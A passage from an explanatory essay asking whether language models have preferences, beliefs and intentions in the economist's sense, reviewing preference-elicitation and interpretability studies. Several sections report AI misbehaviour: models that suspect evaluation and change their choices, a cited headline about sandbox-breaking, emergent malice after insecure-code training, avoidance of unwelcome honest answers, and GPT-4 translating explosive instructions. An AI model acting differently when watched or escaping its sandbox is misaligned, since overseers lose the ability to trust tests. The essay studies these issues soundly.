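| GPT, 11 bundles | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

Rewording the prices does not change any of the budgets, but it lowered GPT's scores, and by more than it lowered people's. In the reworded sharing task, GPT even tended to buy relatively more of whatever had become relatively more expensive.

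A strict behaviourist can attribute preferences to GPT in the original version and deny that it has consistent preferences in the others. That is awkward for anyone who thinks of a preference as a disposition, because a disposition to choose certain amounts of meat and tomatoes shouldn't depend on how the prices are written.

The original results also give a reason for doubt. When Chen and colleagues estimated utility functions from GPT's choices, they got nearly the same one for all four pairs of goods. It gave the two goods almost equal weight and implied buying about four times as much of a good when it was half the price of the other. The estimates for people varied much more, with a weight of 0.735 on their own money against a stranger's, for example, and 0.583 on meat against tomatoes. GPT seems to have applied a single rule for dividing points, without favouring any particular good.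 That is enough for a behaviourist to attribute preferences to it, but a mentalist requires an evaluation of meat against tomatoes, and this rule would work equally well for any two goods.

Another early project, *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024), tested skill at economic reasoning, which is easy to confuse with having preferences. It listed 64 elements of economic rationality, such as transitivity and ignoring sunk costs, and tested 14 models on 49 of them. The multiple-choice questions were drawn from a set of 24,500 that GPT-4 Turbo had written from the project's templates. GPT-4 Turbo also did best. Its performance was excellent up to grade 5 on a 13-grade scale of difficulty, but from grade 9, where the questions included finding a best response in a game, it did no better than guessing. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, couldn't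 reliably beat guessing at all.

Today's models are far more capable, so these scores are mostly of historical interest. The larger limitation is that every question had one correct answer, so *STEER* measures whether a model can work out what a rational agent would do. That ability doesn't amount to having preferences on any of the three views, since an economics student may answer every question correctly and still have circular preferences about holidays.

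### Ranking 500 outcomes

To study preferences directly, researchers need questions without correct answers. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

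They fitted these frequencies with a random-utility model. It treats the utility of an outcome as a quantity that varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of preferring x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Suppose the kayak has a mean utility of 1, $10 has a mean of 0, and both variances are 0.5. The difference averages 1 and has a standard deviation of 1, so the kayak should win 84% of the time. In practice, Mazeika and colleagues worked backwards. They looked for the means and variances that best reproduced the observed frequencies, and checked them against comparisons that they had left out. Choices that went in circles would have given a poor fit.

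The fit improved as models got larger and more capable, judging by their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Circular preferences also became rarer. In the largest models, they appeared in fewer than 1% of the sampled trios of outcomes, compared with the 25% expected if each answer were decided by a coin toss. In Rubinstein's holiday questionnaire, which asked different questions, the median student was inconsistent about 7 of 84 trios, or 8%.

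This is strong evidence of preferences in the behaviourist sense. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a Boston museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This supports the dispositional view a little, because the fitted utilities predicted answers to a different kind of question.

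For mentalists, the interesting result is that Mazeika and colleagues could predict the utilities from the networks' internal activity. They trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that take this activity as input. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the utilities that the researchers had fitted directly. But information can be present in a network without influencing its choices, just as people's shoes might predict their incomes without affecting them.

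The most widely discussed results concern human lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country, of the form

utility of saving N lives = a × ln(N) + b

and compared the curves. If a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the second, then ten lives in the first country have the same utility as one in the second, because ln(10) is 2.3. For GPT-4o, they calculated that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. They add that the model may deny any such ranking if someone asks it outright.

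### When the form of the question changes

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubted that GPT-4o had these preferences about lives. They had the model compare the same countries in pairs and answer on a scale. On a four-point scale, which forced the model to lean one way or the other, it favoured some countries as before. When they added a midpoint meaning "No preference", it chose the midpoint for every pair.

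They didn't estimate exchange rates, so this isn't an exact repetition of the earlier experiment. The midpoint may mean that GPT-4o values the lives equally, or that its training taught it not to compare them. The textbook definition of an agent allows indifference but not a refusal to compare. We could test this by offering GPT-4o a choice between saving five American lives and one Japanese life, with the neutral answer still available. If it values lives equally, it should save the five. If the exchange rate of ten to one is right, it should save the one. If it again expresses no preference, it is probably declining to compare.

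A behaviourist might treat the two scales as two choice situations and report a separate pattern for each. Guala's dispositions can also depend on circumstances, but a disposition that disappears whenever a model may abstain would predict little about real decisions, where abstaining is often possible. A mentalist could suggest that the forced choice brings out a bias that otherwise stays hidden. The answers are consistent with that, but they don't support it over the simpler explanation that each format produces its own answers.

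Khan and colleagues found similar problems with other questions and other models. They gave five leading models of the time 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for an answer's number instead of its text, often changed a model's responses by more than the typical difference between countries. They also had models compare job applicants' cover letters, and the ratings shifted considerably when the models had to give reasons first.

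Mazeika and colleagues had also checked for sensitivity to wording by translating the questions, adding typing errors, relabelling the options and embedding the questions in long software logs. The utilities they estimated for GPT-4o and its smaller version barely changed. The findings are compatible because, in all of those checks, the models still had to choose between two outcomes and could not abstain. GPT-4o seems to have had a stable ranking for that form of question, but this doesn't show that its ranking is stable for other forms.

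The order of the options can affect a model's choice even when the question keeps its form. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investment portfolios by replying with a single letter. In some questions the two portfolios were identical, so an unbiased model would be equally likely to answer A or B. But nine of the 12 scored below 0.1 on an index where 1 means treating the two alike.

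Buchanan and Foster corrected for this using the scores from which a language model picks its next word. The model computes a score for every possible word or piece of a word, and its chance of picking A over B depends on the difference between their scores. Economists use the same formula for people who make mistakes, with the amount of noise in place of a setting called temperature. Suppose A's score is 3 higher than B's when the first portfolio is in position A, and 1 lower after the portfolios swap places. The position adds 1 to A's score relative to B's both times, so the first portfolio's own lead is 2. At a temperature of 1, that lead gives it an 88% chance of being chosen once the effect of position is removed.

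Averaging the answers from both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, can conceal this bias. A model that always picks the first option would be scored as exactly indifferent between every pair of outcomes, just like a model that had compared them and found them equal.

After the correction, the models did well on most of the tests. None preferred a portfolio with both a lower expected return and more risk. On an index of transitivity where 1 is perfect, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857 and the rest scored at least 0.957. They did worst when Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was plainly inferior to one already on offer. This should not have changed the relative odds of choosing the original two, but it did in every model. The models usually still ranked the original two in the same order, but the strength of the preference changed, so the effect matters most when two options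 are close.

All 12 models avoided risk, some much more than others. Buchanan and Foster estimated this with

value = expected return − β × (standard deviation² + expected return²)

where both quantities are in percentage points and β measures risk aversion. Suppose one portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. With a β of 0.003, about what they found for Qwen 3 (8B), the values are 4.6 and 8.9, so it should usually pick the riskier portfolio. With a β of 0.011, as for Ministral 3, the values are 3.6 and 0.5, so it should usually pick the safer one. Anyone who lets a model invest for them is therefore also choosing an attitude to risk, whether or not they have thought about it.

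For models whose weights are public, Buchanan and Foster recorded the scores directly instead of inferring them from choices. These scores are not necessarily utilities, because the formula applies to every word a language model produces. When a model completes "The capital of France is", the score for "Paris" is high, but nobody would take that as evidence that the model likes Paris. Buchanan and Foster accept that the scores count as utilities only if the choices pass further tests. Even then, a mentalist would want some reason to think that the score reflects an evaluation of the portfolios and not just which letter comes next.

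### Choices with consequences

A language model asked to choose between a kayak and $10 receives neither, whichever it picks. Economists have long worried that people's answers to hypothetical questions differ from what they do when something is at stake, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that researchers have found such a gap in language models too.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tried to close the gap by making models do what they chose. They tested 20 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, models chose between doing a certain number of items and doing twice as many. They chose the smaller number more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. This was true even when the outputs were the same length, so the models weren't simply avoiding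 long answers. The difference was greater in more capable models.

In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora. For the rest, Wang and colleagues let models write about anything they liked, which usually produced contemplative essays on subjects such as memory and silence, and then wrote questions that would lead to similar essays. Nearly every model preferred these questions to every type of question that people had asked. The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The researchers estimated that a model would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86% of the time.

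More capable models made fewer circular choices among questions (a correlation of −0.67), as in Mazeika and colleagues' work. Part of this correlation comes from weaker models that tended to pick whichever option was in a certain position. Without the six most biased models, it was −0.60. In a third experiment, on occupational tasks such as accounting or selling property, removing the biased models left only a weak correlation that could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues prefer to keep those models in, because circular choices are incoherent whatever their cause. A strict behaviourist can agree, but on the dispositional view it matters whether a model is responding to the tasks or to their place on the list.

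These experiments are the best evidence so far that language models are disposed to choose some kinds of work over others. Wang and colleagues also argue that the choices have real consequences for the models, which is harder to establish. Sorting 160 words is a burden for a person because it is boring and takes time they could spend on something else. A language model has no free time to lose, so the extra words may be no burden to it, and its choice could be closer to a habit of style than to an attempt to avoid work.

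Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models will work for what they prefer. They first repeated Mazeika and colleagues' procedure with seven models, using outcomes such as saving the lives of people of a certain nationality or enacting a certain policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures for a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would supposedly fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

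If the rankings motivated the models, the entries written for preferred outcomes should have been better. They won 51.2% of the comparisons, no different from chance. The models could do better work, since their entries won 76.8% of the time when they were urged to make an effort, and 61.2% when they were called "world-class" instead of "skilled". They also responded to some consequences, writing worse entries when success would fund something harmful than when the researchers mentioned no sponsor.

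This result counts against the idea that the fitted utilities are goals. We expect a person who strongly prefers an outcome to give up something for it, and both Guala and the mentalists expect preferences to affect behaviour in this way. A defender of the utilities could reply that the models may not have believed in the sponsor. A strong preference combined with doubt can look like a weak preference, as in the example of the last apple.

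To test that reply, researchers would have to measure beliefs as well as preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) does this by asking models for probabilities and estimating their utilities from their choices. This makes it possible to tell whether a bad decision comes from false beliefs or unwanted preferences. The models fell short of maximising expected utility, although the method can't show what goes on inside them.

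Wang and colleagues' results are easier to reconcile with Zhou and Ackerman's than they first appear. In Wang and colleagues' study a model chose what to write next, while in Zhou and Ackerman's a model had to write something better now to bring about a distant result. Language models may well have stable dispositions about their own output without pursuing the states of the world that they rank consistently.

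### Models that suspect a test

All these experiments assume that a model's choices in a test resemble its choices elsewhere, an assumption that is getting weaker. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two releases, from November 2026, as the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), both were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use.

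A model can also treat a situation as a test without saying so, as Anthropic reported of Mythos 5 in June. For Mythos 5.2, the company therefore examined the model's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced at least one of its choices. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. But as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gives little or no estimate of how, or how much, treating the situation as a test changed the model's behaviour.

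A shopper might leave the last apple for fear of looking greedy. An economist who watched her only in a crowded shop would see consistent choices, but would wrongly predict what she would do in an empty one.

Wang and colleagues think suspicion is less of a problem for their experiments than for most, partly because nobody could easily guess the "right" choice between sorting words and inventing metaphors. That seems reasonable, and it suggests the problem is worst for questions like the value of Japanese and American lives, where a model that suspects a test can easily guess which answer would look best. The 43% figure comes from audits of behaviour, not from preference experiments, so we can't assume that a model is as suspicious when someone offers it two writing tasks.

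A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what the model is disposed to do in general, though not for a behaviourist who wants only to summarise the choices in an experiment. A company could reduce the problem by letting a model make choices in the course of ordinary work, such as which of two real customers' requests to handle first, and comparing these with its choices in a test.

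### Telling the three views apart

More questions of the same kind won't settle whether these systems have preferences in more than the behaviourist sense, because all three views are compatible with consistent answers. Researchers would learn more by varying what a system must give up to get an option. Wang and colleagues offered choices between two amounts of one task or between two different tasks, but they didn't vary the amount of one task against a fixed amount of another.

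Suppose a model chooses to invent 10 metaphors rather than sort 40 words. We could offer it 10 metaphors or 30 words, then 10 metaphors or 20 words, and so on, until it switched to sorting. Then we could repeat the series with the options reordered, with the question reworded, and with permission to decline both tasks. If the model always switched at about 15 words, it would be trading the tasks off in a stable way, which the dispositional view requires. If it switched at 35 words in one version and at 5 in another, its choices would only show a separate pattern for each way of asking.

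Mentalists need evidence that an inner state produces the choices, and changing the network is one way to get it. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to have particular levels of risk aversion, and its choices between portfolios closely matched the targets. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to choose as a simulated assembly of American citizens would, and found that the change carried over to situations not covered in training. At least for language models, these results partly answer Clarke's doubt that anyone could give a chooser whatever ranking they liked.

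It doesn't show that the training changed a preference, though, since the training may only have taught the model how to answer one type of question. We could test this by making a model more cautious about portfolios and checking whether it also recommends more insurance and allows more time for a project. If it did, a single inner state would be a good explanation for all three changes. Researchers could also interfere with the internal activity that Mazeika and colleagues' probes detect, and check whether the model's choices and efforts change as the fitted utilities predict.

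## Do AI systems have beliefs and intentions, or is that only a way of describing them?

The models that wrote no better for outcomes they ranked highly may not have believed that the sponsor would pay. We can't tell without some idea of what it would mean for an AI system to believe something. Philosophers disagree about what belief is even in people, and their disagreement resembles the one about preferences.

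### The party planner

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, examine what each of the main theories of belief implies about language agents. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant is a program that keeps a long text file of what it has observed. The program sends the important parts of this file to a language model, which draws general conclusions and plans the next day. The program then adds these conclusions and plans to the file. One inhabitant started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met and invited every resident, asked what they would like to do at the party, and used their answers in its plans.

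For interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has the beliefs and desires that make rational sense of its behaviour. The party planner easily meets this standard, since little other than such beliefs and desires connects those conversations.

It also qualifies on a purely behavioural version of the dispositional view. In Robert Stalnaker's formulation, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it were true. If the planner's file lists the residents as wanting music, the planner will tend to act in ways that would produce a good party if they did want it.

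For representationalists, a belief must also be an item inside the believer that has content and affects what the believer does. Jerry Fodor required that such items can be true or false, have causal powers, and roughly follow the common-sense rules about beliefs and desires. The planner's file is full of English sentences that seem to meet all three conditions. If someone deleted every mention of the party, the preparations would presumably stop. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that such an agent's language of thought is English.

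The theory with the strictest requirements for internal structure fits a language agent surprisingly well. But the sentences in the agent's file affect behaviour only because a language model reads them. A shopping list on a fridge also contains sentences that affect what someone buys, and nobody attributes desires to the fridge. So if anything here has beliefs, it must be the file and the network together. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves doubt that a language model on its own has desires stable enough to make it an agent. Goldstein and Levinstein, who consider language models without such a file, find the evidence about their dispositions to act suggestive but not decisive.

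Some theories make consciousness a condition for having beliefs or desires. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something partly consists in being disposed to have certain experiences, such as feeling surprised when you turn out to be wrong. On this view, if the planner has no experiences, it is at best a borderline believer. According to the hedonic theory of desire, wanting a party is being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems that one will happen, so a planner without feelings has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that most theories don't require consciousness. If intelligent aliens landed, we could know that they had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious.

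Whether the planner is conscious may matter a great deal for its welfare, which is Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's subject, but it matters much less for predicting whether the planner will invite the neighbours.

They also worry about theories that count too many things as believers. A skilled puppeteer could make a marionette behave exactly like a person with beliefs, but we explain each of its movements by the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement. They suggest that nothing has beliefs if its behaviour depends in this way on another mind's thoughts about that behaviour. This excludes characters in novels and also companies. When Microsoft sues Google, for example, a lawyer files the papers while thinking about what Microsoft is doing. They call the beliefs of companies a useful fiction.

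Ross can accept that, since his firms need utility functions, not minds. It may be more of a problem for the party planner. The language model behind it receives a description of a character and predicts what that character would do next, which is very close to what a novelist does. If the network has beliefs about the character, the network is controlling a character that has no beliefs of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can answer that the network has no beliefs, but then whether the planner has beliefs depends on the network having none.

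### What can a thermostat believe?

Some researchers have tried to say exactly when it makes sense to treat a system as having beliefs and goals. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start with a machine whose workings we know. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a series of decisions by someone who can't directly see the state of the world.) To interpret the machine, we assign a belief to each of its internal states, meaning a probability for each way the world might be. We also assign it a goal, in the form of rewards. The interpretation has to pass two tests:

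- When the machine receives an input and changes state, the new belief must be the one that Bayes' rule gives, starting from the old belief.
- In every state, the machine must take the best action, given its belief and its goal.

We can try this on a thermostat that checks a sensor every minute, stores the reading as one of two states, "cold" or "warm", and turns the heater on if the state is "cold" and off if it is "warm". Suppose we say the thermostat believes that the sensor is always right, that a cold room has a 90% chance of being warm a minute later with the heater on and 10% with it off, and that a warm room has a 90% chance of staying warm either way. Suppose also that it gets 10 points for each warm minute and loses 1 for each minute of heating.

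The thermostat passes the first test because an infallible reading settles what to believe, whatever came before. It also passes the second. In a warm room, heating loses a point and changes nothing, so the heater should be off. In a cold room, heating also loses a point, but it raises the chance of warmth in the next minute by 80 percentage points. A warm minute is worth 11 points more than a cold one (10 for the warmth and 1 for not heating), so heating gains an expected 0.8 × 11 = 8.8 points. The heater should therefore be on, unless the thermostat heavily discounts the next minute.

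Not every interpretation works. Suppose we instead interpret the thermostat as believing that its sensor is right only 80% of the time. If it has just run the heater and reads "cold", it should put the chance of a cold room at 31%, because the heating has probably worked. If it ran the heater, read "warm", switched off for a minute and then read "cold", the chance should be 36%. But the thermostat is in the same state both times, so that state can't represent both beliefs. A machine needs more states to solve problems like this. The machine in Biehl and Virgo's own example has an internal state that can be any number from 0 to 1, which they interpret as a probability, and its action changes at about 0.12.

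Unfortunately, an absurd interpretation of the thermostat passes as well as the sensible one:

| | Sensible | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| What a "cold" reading means | The room is cold | The room is warm |
| What the heater does | Warms a cold room | Cools a warm room |
| What the thermostat wants | A warm room, with little use of the heater | A cold room, with little use of the heater |

The reversed thermostat is wrong about its sensor and its heater, but it updates its beliefs properly and acts reasonably on them. Biehl and Virgo accept such cases because they require beliefs to be consistent, but the beliefs need not be correct. We prefer the sensible interpretation because we know what heaters do, which is a fact about the room rather than the thermostat's inner workings.

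McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider only how a system would respond to any series of inputs, not its inner workings. They treat the system as trying to make some event happen at least once, in an environment it may be wrong about. They prove that every system can be interpreted this way, though the interpretation may be trivial, such as one in which the system will achieve its goal whatever it does.

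They also prove that any system without randomness can be interpreted so that its behaviour is the only best one. The interpretation attributes to the system a belief that doing anything else would ruin its chances forever. A stone that lies in a field all year, for example, can be interpreted as believing this about moving. A consumer who tosses a coin, like Becker's, has no such interpretation, because if tossing a coin between two options is best, then choosing either one without the coin must be just as good.

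Their work also shows how easily an observer can mistake a goal for a belief. Suppose a program has to get a message to a customer at least once. It has sent an email, which had a 90% chance of arriving, and it will never learn whether it arrived. The program should now post a letter, because a second email would arrive only if the first one did, while a letter would arrive even if the email address doesn't work. Someone who saw it post the letter might conclude that it was sure the email address didn't work, when it thought the address probably did.

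McGregor and colleagues say that their framework gives no way to judge which interpretations are better or more natural. That is a large omission, because a consistent interpretation is easy to find. To distinguish the party planner from the stone, we need either Dennett's requirement that talk of beliefs improve on other descriptions, or some further fact about the system.

### Would it act differently?

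*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change how it acts if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything could, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it wouldn't change its shape if the pipe were wider.

In one example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares. There is a 90% chance that cheese is on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it aims 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. If it aims right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. If the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips 75% of the time, aiming right succeeds only 30% of the time. A mouse that has learned this should now aim left, and it counts as an agent if it does.

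Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat alone as an agent, because it would go on switching the device on in a cold room even if an electrician replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most programs that learn by trial and error and then stop learning.

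This test uses two kinds of fact that the as-if accounts leave out: what a system would do if its actions had different effects, and how it came to be the way it is. It adds no facts about the system's internals, since any mechanism that adapts will do. It also explains why the reversed interpretation of the thermostat seems silly, which is that the thermostat's designers were responding to what heaters do.

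A language agent can pass more of Kenton and colleagues' test without its makers' help. Suppose we tell an agent running a shop that the number it enters will set the discount instead of the price from tomorrow. A competent agent will enter different numbers without being retrained. The program that buys the first plane ticket to score at least 70 would carry on as before if "buy" came to mean "cancel". A language agent and this program might buy the same tickets under normal conditions, but the test distinguishes them and predicts which will still be useful after the airline changes its website.

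The test's result depends partly on the modeller's choices. Kenton and colleagues point out that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeller includes, and that how much detail the model includes may affect whether the test finds an agent. Their method also merges agents that share a goal. If a robot helps a person get what the person wants, the method treats the two as one agent, though Kenton and colleagues say it should find two.

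### Intentions

An economic agent's options, beliefs and preferences determine what it chooses, so intentions have no separate role. Suppose a trader decides on Monday to sell some shares on Friday. If we model the trader as a standard economic agent, it compares its options again on Friday and sells only if selling is still best. Monday's decision gives it no reason to choose a worse option.

A strategy in game theory resembles a plan, since it specifies what a player would do in every situation that could arise. But a strategy usually counts as credible only if the player would choose each step anyway on reaching it, so having adopted the strategy doesn't itself affect the choice. The person who prefers 100 to 50 ten days ahead and takes the 50 on the day may have broken a resolution, but the standard model represents only two conflicting rankings.

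The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that this leaves out people's need to settle some questions in advance, because they have limited time to think and have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. On Bratman's account, an intention is part of a plan and constrains later reasoning in three ways. Someone who intends to give a party on Friday has to work out how, including where to hold it. They stop considering options that conflict with the party, such as a concert on the same evening. And they don't reopen the question without a reason, even though they could.

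Intentions in this sense can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. A traveller with two equally good routes to the airport has no preference between them, but after picking one, she looks up the parking for that route and ignores the other. An agent that could instantly recalculate everything would not need such intentions, which may be why economists rarely find they need the concept.

The party planner has something similar, because its plan for the day goes into its file and shapes what it does until something leads it to revise the plan. To find out whether it has intentions in Bratman's sense, we could offer it a slightly better date for the party after it had chosen one but before it had told anyone. An agent without intentions would weigh the dates afresh each time someone mentioned one, while an agent with intentions would need a stronger reason to change. Once the invitations had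 gone out, an ordinary economic agent would also need a stronger reason, because it would take into account the trouble of telling everyone about the change.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define a different kind of intention, the one with which someone acts. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if, were that outcome guaranteed anyway, some other action would be at least as good for the agent. Alice intends to make her plants grow by watering them, because she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car too. He would leave the garage alone if he were certain to get the money, but he would still start the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway. So he intends to get the money but doesn't intend to destroy the car.

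The definition gives clear answers about pricing software. Suppose a program can charge a low price this month, which earns 5 and puts a rival out of business, or a high price, which earns 8 and leaves the rival in business. Next month it will earn 12 if the rival has gone and 8 otherwise. The low price earns 17 in total and the high price 16, so the program charges the low price. If the rival were closing anyway, the high price would earn 8 + 12 = 20, so the program would charge the high price. By the definition, the program therefore intends to put the rival out of business.

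Now suppose that the low price earns 10 this month, and that another rival will soon move in, so next month's profit is 8 whatever happens. The low price earns more over the two months, 18 to 16, and would still earn more if the first rival were closing anyway, so the closure is only a side effect.

Ward and colleagues also cover people who act for several reasons at once. If Alice gives to charity to help others, impress her friends and save tax, and would not give for any one of these reasons alone, she intends all three outcomes. She doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, because that isn't one of her reasons for giving.

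This definition of intention requires only options, beliefs about consequences and a utility function, all of which economists already use. Intention in Bratman's sense requires adding a state that continues to constrain the agent after it has chosen.

Because nobody can easily read an AI system's beliefs, Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test, which checks whether the system acts differently when the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two definitions agree for a system that always does the best thing, however the situation changes, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. They then tried the test on GPT-4 in a few conversations. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin,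 so it had apparently intended to get help to the user. In another conversation, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, stopped if the user had already mentioned bananas, and continued if the user had mentioned apples.

In another case, the test went wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when a user asked, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4. Or it may have recognised this from the start, and the mention of C-4 led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful.

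Either way, besides guaranteeing an outcome, the extra sentence gave GPT-4 information or changed which of its aims mattered most. The same could be true of the ambulance. This is the same problem as with the two shoppers and the last apple, but worse, because the tester may change beliefs and aims at once.

### Whose beliefs?

The discussion so far assumes that we know whose beliefs we are asking about. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a language model in conversation is playing a character. When the text so far is a conversation with a helpful assistant, the model continues it with what such an assistant would plausibly say. The character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the network that produces it has none, and in their view it has no true voice of its own behind the characters.

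Suppose someone asks a network whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup who the champions are, and it answers France. A person who gave this answer would be honestly mistaken. According to Shanahan and colleagues, the network is playing the part of a well-informed person from the standpoint of 2018, when France won.

"Role play with large language models" compares a conversation with a language model to the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it thinks of an object and sticks to it. A language model asked to do the same doesn't choose an object, but gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If we ask it to reveal the object, and then have it generate that reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits the answers equally well. The model would pass for a player with an intention in Bratman's sense, but no settled choice guided its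 answers.

Shanahan and colleagues add that this is easy to fix. The model can write down an object where the other player can't see it, then consult the note before every answer. The party planner's file serves the same purpose. A language agent's intention may well be a sentence in a file, and someone who edits the file can change the intention.

They were writing about networks that had only learned to predict text. Today's assistants go through much more training, which might have given the network aims of its own. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that the earlier account still largely holds, and that the later training mainly refines one character, the Assistant. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, just as we can discuss what a character in a story believes. They are unsure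 how complete this account is. The view at the other extreme is that the network has its own purposes and plays the Assistant only to serve them.

One experiment helps to separate the character from the network. Researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. The network had learned a fact about a character, much as a reader might, and whether "the model" was disposed to speak German depended on whether it was playing that character.

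Models trained to write insecure code that the user didn't ask for sometimes go on to express a wish to harm people. If the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, this broader change disappears, although the code is the same. Marks and colleagues explain that sabotaging someone's program is evidence of a malicious character, while writing faulty code on request isn't. The training seems to teach the network what sort of character would write the code, and not just how to write it. A behaviourist can still describe the difference, since the requests differ, but would have had no particular reason to predict it.

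In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to conversation threads. The terms leave open whether these are real beliefs and desires, which is convenient for an economist. If Max, the cautious store manager persona, predicts that demand will fall, we can use the prediction to work out what Max will charge without deciding whether Max really believes it. But to find out what every shop that uses the same network will expect, we would have to ask a variety of personas and see which predictions they shared.

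### Looking inside

Researchers can also examine the network directly, which economists can rarely do with people. As with preferences, finding information in a network isn't enough to show that it has a belief, because the network may not use that information. The better experiments change the network's internal activity and observe how its behaviour responds.

In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found a direction in the internal activity of several language models that separated true statements from false ones. Shifting the activity along that direction could make a model treat a false statement as true. This is roughly what a representationalist requires of a belief: an inner state that bears on whether something is so and affects what the system does. But the finding is evidence of how a network processes statements, and the state needn't be what the character it plays believes, because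 a network playing a liar or a flat-earther also has to keep track of what is true.

Lindsey and other researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. After a line of verse that ended in "grab it", the network's activity already represented "rabbit" before the model began the next line, which ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". This is a small plan of Bratman's kind, because a choice about the end of the line constrains the words leading up to it. Unlike the player of twenty questions, the network had chosen a particular word in advance, although the plan covered only one line.

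Evidence about internal representations also bears on whether the goals belong to the network or to the Assistant, the character it plays. Marks and colleagues report that language models use the same internal representations for the Assistant as for other characters. For instance, representations of flattery, secrecy and sarcasm are active when a network processes text about people with those traits. When researchers artificially activated these representations during a conversation, the Assistant began to flatter, keep secrets or be sarcastic. This supports the view that the Assistant is a character, but not the view that the character's goals are the only ones, since a network with goals of its own might use the same representations to play the part.

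Looking inside a system could settle some questions that its behaviour leaves open. In the C-4 case, researchers could check whether the network's activity represented explosives while it was producing the first translation. If it didn't, GPT-4 probably hadn't recognised the instructions. If it did, they could suppress that representation when the user mentions C-4 and see whether the refusal disappears. They could also check whether the pricing program represents the rival's closure before it sets the low price, and whether it still charges that price when they remove the representation. To test this from prices alone, a regulator would have to wait for a rival that was closing anyway.

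## Will more capable AI systems come to resemble the ideal economic agent?

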